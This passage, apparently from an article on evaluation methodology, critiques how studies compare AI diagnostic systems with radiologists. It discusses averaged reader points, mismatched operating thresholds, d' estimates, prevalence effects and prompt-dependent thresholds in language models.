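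Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing AI with clinicians used such averages or measures derived from them. They reanalyzed several well-known studies by fitting a summary ROC curve through the individual readers' points. In one skin cancer study, the average of 22 dermatologists fell below the AI's curve, but Oakden-Rayner and Palmer judged that only four of the dermatologists did worse than that average. The dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI.

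The summary curve's AUC of 0.97 is less certain than the conclusion that averaging made the dermatologists look worse. The curve extends beyond the thresholds the readers used, and Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated most of the readers' results by eye from published graphs. Readers may differ in skill as well as threshold, as Chan and colleagues found for pneumonia, in which case no single curve describes them all.

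*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) avoids averaging by representing the typical mammogram reader with the curve of one real radiologist, the one with the sixth-highest AUC out of 12. This method is simple, but it requires graded ratings from every reader, and the result depends on one person.

An average can also hide which readers caused a difference. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a study of a bowel obstruction in children, the AI had a specificity of 81.7% and the three radiologists averaged 77.1%. Two of the radiologists had higher specificities than the AI (87.2% and 89%, though neither difference was significant). The third had only 55%, which accounts for the AI's entire advantage in specificity. Its advantage in sensitivity was much larger, 81.7% against an average of 49.7%, so the AI may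 well have discriminated better anyway.

#### Unmatched operating points

Comparing only sensitivity can rank the worse discriminator higher. In the reader-study cases of *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, the AI had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 50.0%, while the original radiology reports had 80.1% and 96.9%. By the equal-variance formulas, d' was about 1.6 for the AI and 2.7 for the reports, so the AI was worse at telling strokes from non-strokes and found more strokes because its threshold was much lower.

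*Early and Prediagnostic Detection of Pancreatic Cancer from Computed Tomography* (Li, Bassi and colleagues, 2026) has a smaller mismatch. Its system, ePAI, detected 79% of early cancers in the reader study, while 30 radiologists and trainees averaged 29%. The abstract reports this gain in sensitivity at a "comparable specificity of 95.4%", but 95.4% was the readers' specificity and ePAI's was 92.9%.

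According to the equal-variance formulas, if the readers had lowered their threshold until their specificity was also 92.9%, their sensitivity would have risen from 29% to about 37%. The threshold mismatch therefore accounts for about 8 of the 50 points. Averaging 30 sets of yes-or-no answers lowers the readers' apparent performance further, by an amount we can't calculate from these averages. The choice of scans also favored the AI, because it included 13 scans with cancer that radiologists had already missed in practice. ePAI probably did discriminate better, but by less than the 50-point gap suggests.

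When readers give only yes-or-no answers, it is fairer to plot each reader's point separately than to average the points. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* did this for 33 readers, and all 33 points fell below the AI's curve for detecting lesions.

#### A comparison with graded ratings

Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection*, handled the comparison better. In their study, PANORAMA, 68 radiologists read CT scans from a set of 391 patients, 144 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The researchers chose a margin of 0.05 in AUC in advance, to test first whether the AI was not meaningfully worse than the radiologists. The AI's AUC was 0.92 and the radiologists' was 0.88, a large enough difference to show that the AI was better.

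According to OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study*, the radiologists rated each scan from 0 to 100 and also on a six-point scale. This gave them a curve of their own and let the researchers match operating points:

| Matched on | Compared | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of 73.8% | Cancers missed | 13 | 21 |
| Sensitivity of 85.6% | False alarms | 48 | 65 |
| Sensitivity of 96.1% | False alarms | 85 | 138 |

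The AI did better at all three points, so a difference in threshold can't explain its lead. Matching does give the AI a small advantage, because it uses the correct diagnoses to choose the AI's threshold. In a clinic, someone would have to choose the threshold before knowing who had cancer.

PANORAMA is better evidence of the AI's capability than of how it would perform in clinical use. Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026), in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, point out that 37% of the patients in the reader study had cancer, compared with about 1.6% to 7.3% in high-risk groups under surveillance. The radiologists also knew they were looking for pancreatic cancer and had no patient histories.

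On the full test set, the AI had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 83.5%. If those rates held, about 75% of its alarms would be real at a prevalence of 37%, but only about 8% at 1.6%. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d' of about 2, so with the same weights on misses and false alarms, the formula for the best threshold puts c about 1.8 higher at 1.6% prevalence than at 37%. A threshold that suited the study would be far too low for surveillance, even if the ROC curve were the same in both.

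#### Language models and readers

A threshold can also make a language model look better than it is. When Güzel and colleagues compared models on whether devices were in a safe position, Claude was significantly more accurate than its rival in most comparisons. It had called nearly every device normal, and 93% to 99% of them were. In most of the nine comparisons where the radiologists' lead over a model was not significant, the model had also given the most common answer. A threshold that suited the mix of cases raised accuracy, but balanced accuracy showed that the models could hardly tell safe positions from unsafe ones.

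Studies comparing AI with radiologists also report results in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, could not pool the chest X-ray studies, partly because those studies looked for different conditions and compared the AI with different kinds of readers. One of the fracture studies reported only accuracy, which doesn't separate the effect of the threshold from discrimination.

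A language model's threshold can also depend on the prompt, so a study that uses only one may test the model at an unusually strict or lax threshold. A study that picks the best of several prompts gives the model an adjustment that the radiologists didn't get. A fairer comparison would plot the curve from the model's yes-no margins under each wording, mark the point its answers produce, and add a separate point for each radiologist. If the prompt states how serious each type of error is or the expected prevalence, the radiologists should get the same information.
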